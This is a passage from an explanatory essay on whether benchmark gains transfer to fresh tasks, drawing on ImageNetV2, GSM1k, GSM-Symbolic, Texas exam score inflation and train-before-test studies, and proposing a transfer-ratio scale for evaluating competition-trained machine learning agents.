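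Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later explained why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. The ImageNetV2 team had shown each candidate photograph to about ten people and matched old and new photographs by the share who accepted the label, which is a noisy estimate with so few people. The candidates came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and included many unclear pictures, so a new photograph with a high share was often an unclear one that had scored well by chance. An old photograph with the same share was more likely to be as clear as it seemed. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 people about each photograph, and they accepted the label 85.2% of the time for old photographs and 80.7% for new ones. After the researchers corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

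An evaluator who matches new Kaggle contests to old ones by a rough measure of difficulty could make the same error. If the new contests are harder on average, those rated as easy as the old ones will often be harder than rated.

The straight line also suggests a test that needs fewer resources. An evaluator could run many general-purpose models on old and fresh competitions, draw the line through their scores, and check whether competition-trained models fall below it. The general-purpose models' scores would show how much harder the fresh tasks are. Adding models makes the line more accurate, but it doesn't replace adding tasks, because every model would be tested on the same small sample of competitions.

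### School arithmetic: a smaller drop with better evidence behind it

In one test of language models, some of the drop probably did come from the training data. GSM8K is a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

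The team at Scale AI, a data company, matched the new problems to the old ones more carefully than most evaluators can, using the number of steps and the size of the answers. When they hid one new problem among four old ones, people picked it out 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

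Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probabilities to the text of the old problems (r² = 0.36), which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems. The strongest models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even a model with a clear drop could have real skill. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points but solved over half of the new problems.

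These results are too old to measure current AI, but researchers still disagree about what such a gap means. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the gap is consistent with memorization, but also with imperfect matching or habits suited to GSM8K's style. Later work has weakened a similar claim about another variant. In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) took 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Scores fell for all 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models could not genuinely reason. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of those models. They treated the 50 versions of a problem as related, which leaves 100 independent problems instead of 5,000, and found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger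 numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the significance in half of the remaining cases.

Neither arithmetic study compared a trained model with its own starting model. GSM1k did test two models trained only on data from before GSM8K appeared, which serves a similar purpose, and found almost no drop. But both models solve so few of these problems that a drop would be hard to see.

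### School exams and audit exams

Education researchers have for decades compared gains, instead of scores, on two kinds of exam. A high-stakes exam decides whether students graduate or how officials rate their schools, so teachers have a strong reason to prepare students for it. An audit exam covers similar skills but doesn't have those consequences. If students learned more, scores on both exams should rise.

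In the 1990s, scores on the Texas state exam, TAAS, rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared TAAS scores with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal exam given to a sample of students across the country. It measured gains in standard deviations because pass rates depend on the pass mark, just as Kaggle medal rates depend on the medal cutoff.

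White fourth graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state exam between 1994 and 1998, but only 0.13 on NAEP, or 42% as much. White students nationally gained about 0.05, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Subtracting 0.05 from both gains lowers the ratio to 0.08/0.26, or 31%. Black and Hispanic students gained even more on the state exam, up to 0.49, while students of colour gained 0.15 on NAEP, no more than students of colour nationally.

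The national trend serves the same purpose here as the second control for AI models, which is a copy of the starting model given the same amount of other training. Without that control, general progress would be mistaken for transfer.

School rankings changed too, unlike the rankings of image classifiers. Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 students in 20 Texas schools. School averages on those three tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with each other, but averages on the state mathematics exam had a correlation of only 0.02 with those on the other mathematics test. Twenty schools are too few for precise correlations, and they weren't a random sample, but one would expect this pattern if some schools had prepared for the state exam much more narrowly than others.

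The same state's results were better in fourth-grade mathematics, where NAEP gains were between 0.25 and 0.43. These were well above the national trend but still smaller than the gains on the state exam. A different RAND team had praised Texas's NAEP results that same year, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the apparent conflict between the two reports. Conclusions about transfer can depend on the subject and the comparison group, so evaluators should choose both before they see the scores.

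*Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* finds considerable inflation of this kind beyond Texas, in several states with quite different exams. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that Kentucky teachers credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge. *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the case against high-stakes tests rests on thin evidence, including an experiment in an unnamed district with unnamed tests. That objection applies less to the Texas comparison, which uses public scores from two named exams.

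Audit exams are also imperfect, because students may not try as hard on them and the material may differ. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* describes an alternative that puts unfamiliar audit questions inside the high-stakes exam, so the same students answer them on the same day. In three trials with mathematics exams, many of the audit questions worked as intended. A machine learning benchmark could also mix in tasks that need the same skills but have an unusual format, such as a missing metric or a misleading sample solution.

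### Giving every model the same practice

An evaluator can try to remove the advantage of practice instead of finding new tasks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the researchers trained every model on the same practice questions, both leads shrank to about half a point.

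The newer models seem to have led on MMLU because they were better at its multiple-choice format, and probably not because they had memorized answers. On two other tests, newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in that format, and then a similar gap appeared.

Giving models equal practice also makes benchmarks rank them more similarly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same training before testing them on each of 24 benchmarks. Average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%.

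*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) comes closest to competition training, because its models had already been trained on mathematics, in many cases through reinforcement learning. These models scored on average 27 points higher than their common base model. Wang and Heckel then gave all the models, including the base model, more reinforcement learning, first on one problem with a known answer and then on the benchmark questions. For the benchmark questions, they treated the model's most frequent answer as correct. The lead almost disappeared after this training, but models that had learned from a stronger teacher's solutions kept theirs. This may matter for MLExpert, because more than half of its gain from competition-style training came from imitating a teacher.

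Wang and Heckel read the result as a sign that much of the reported progress comes from familiarity with the task. The base model could catch up with little extra practice, but that practice was reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it may also have taught the base model some of the skills the other models already had.

This problem would be worse with Kaggle. Giving the starting model all of the competition training would turn it into the trained model, so the lead would disappear whatever the training had taught. The practice given to both models therefore has to be small and focused on the format. For example, both could practise on trivial competitions where the only difficulty is reading the files, saving a valid submission and managing the time limit. If the trained model still led on new competitions, format habits would be unlikely to explain its lead.

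Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on a useful task legitimate and call training on the test task "not a malpractice". Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept that direct testing is still useful for judging a model as people will use it. A company that wants help with Kaggle-style prediction problems has no reason to discount a model because it was trained on them.

The objection fails when the developer claims more than that. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that matching an exam to a worthwhile curriculum doesn't prevent inflated scores, because an exam can include only part of what students should know and teachers can concentrate on that part. Kaggle tasks are worthwhile too, but they rarely require an engineer to choose the metric or question the data. The same 30-point gain can therefore accurately measure improvement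 at Kaggle-style tasks while greatly overstating improvement at machine learning engineering.

### A proposed scale for transfer ratios

Researchers have agreed on no threshold for teaching to the test. The scale below is a proposal. It applies to fresh competitions that resemble the old ones in data type and difficulty, and it uses the 95% interval of the transfer ratio instead of the ratio alone:

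| Position of the 95% interval | Proposed reading |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 0.8 | The benchmark gain is close to the gain on fresh tasks |
| Entirely above 0.5, but partly below 0.8 | At least half of the gain carried over |
| Includes 0.5 | Undecided |
| Entirely below 0.5 | Teaching to the test |

At a ratio of 0.5, the improvement on the benchmark is twice the improvement on fresh tasks, which seems a fair meaning for "much more" in a definition of teaching to the test. At 0.8 it is only a quarter larger, a difference that would change few decisions. As expected, ImageNet's slope of 1.11 is above both ratios, and the figures for white students' reading gains in Texas, 0.31 to 0.42, are below both.

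The interval matters because ratios are so noisy. An approximate standard error is

SE(ratio) ≈ √(SE_fresh² + ratio² × SE_old²) / gain_old.

Suppose the gain is 30 points on old tasks, with a standard error of 5, and 15 points on fresh ones, with a standard error of 7. The ratio of the fresh gain to the old one is 0.5 and its standard error is 0.25, so the interval runs from about 0 to 1. This result could not distinguish between half of the improvement carrying over and all or none of it doing so. The formula for the ratio's standard error fails when the gain on old tasks is small compared with its own error. It is safer to resample whole tasks many times and recompute the ratio, keeping related competitions together. ML-Agent's ratio of 0.84 would also be inconclusive, because it falls to 0.24 without two of its tasks.

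For a 30-point benchmark gain, a ratio below 0.5 means that the trained model's lead shrinks by more than 15 points on fresh tasks. The raw drop in its score could be any size. Under the assumptions used above, if nothing carried over, an evaluator would need about 85 tasks in each set, with three runs per model, for an 80% chance of placing the whole interval below 0.5. For a 21-point gain, like Frontis-MA1's, the evaluator would need about 170. Kaggle's larger contests would take three years to supply 85 tasks and six to supply 170, so a practical test will need continuous scores, more runs, and some of the smaller contests.

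A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show full transfer either. The evaluator has to show that any shortfall is smaller than a limit set in advance, which is why the top row requires the whole interval to lie above 0.8. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses equivalence tests like this for changes in model behaviour, and checks its method by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Evaluators of competition training could also check that their method detects a known problem by deliberately training a copy of the model on the old test tasks. The method won't reliably flag milder cases if it doesn't flag that copy.

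The scale doesn't suit tasks that are far from Kaggle. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, points out that when training and test tasks are unrelated, a lack of improvement may only mean that there was nothing to transfer. It therefore specifies beforehand what knowledge should carry over from the five training tasks to the five test tasks in each group. For competition training, such a list might include choosing a sound validation split, noticing leaked labels and stopping when a score can no longer be trusted. If a model gained 30 points on old competitions and nothing on new tasks that required exactly those skills, a lack of anything to transfer would be a poor explanation for the low ratio, though it could explain the same result on a question about protein chemistry.
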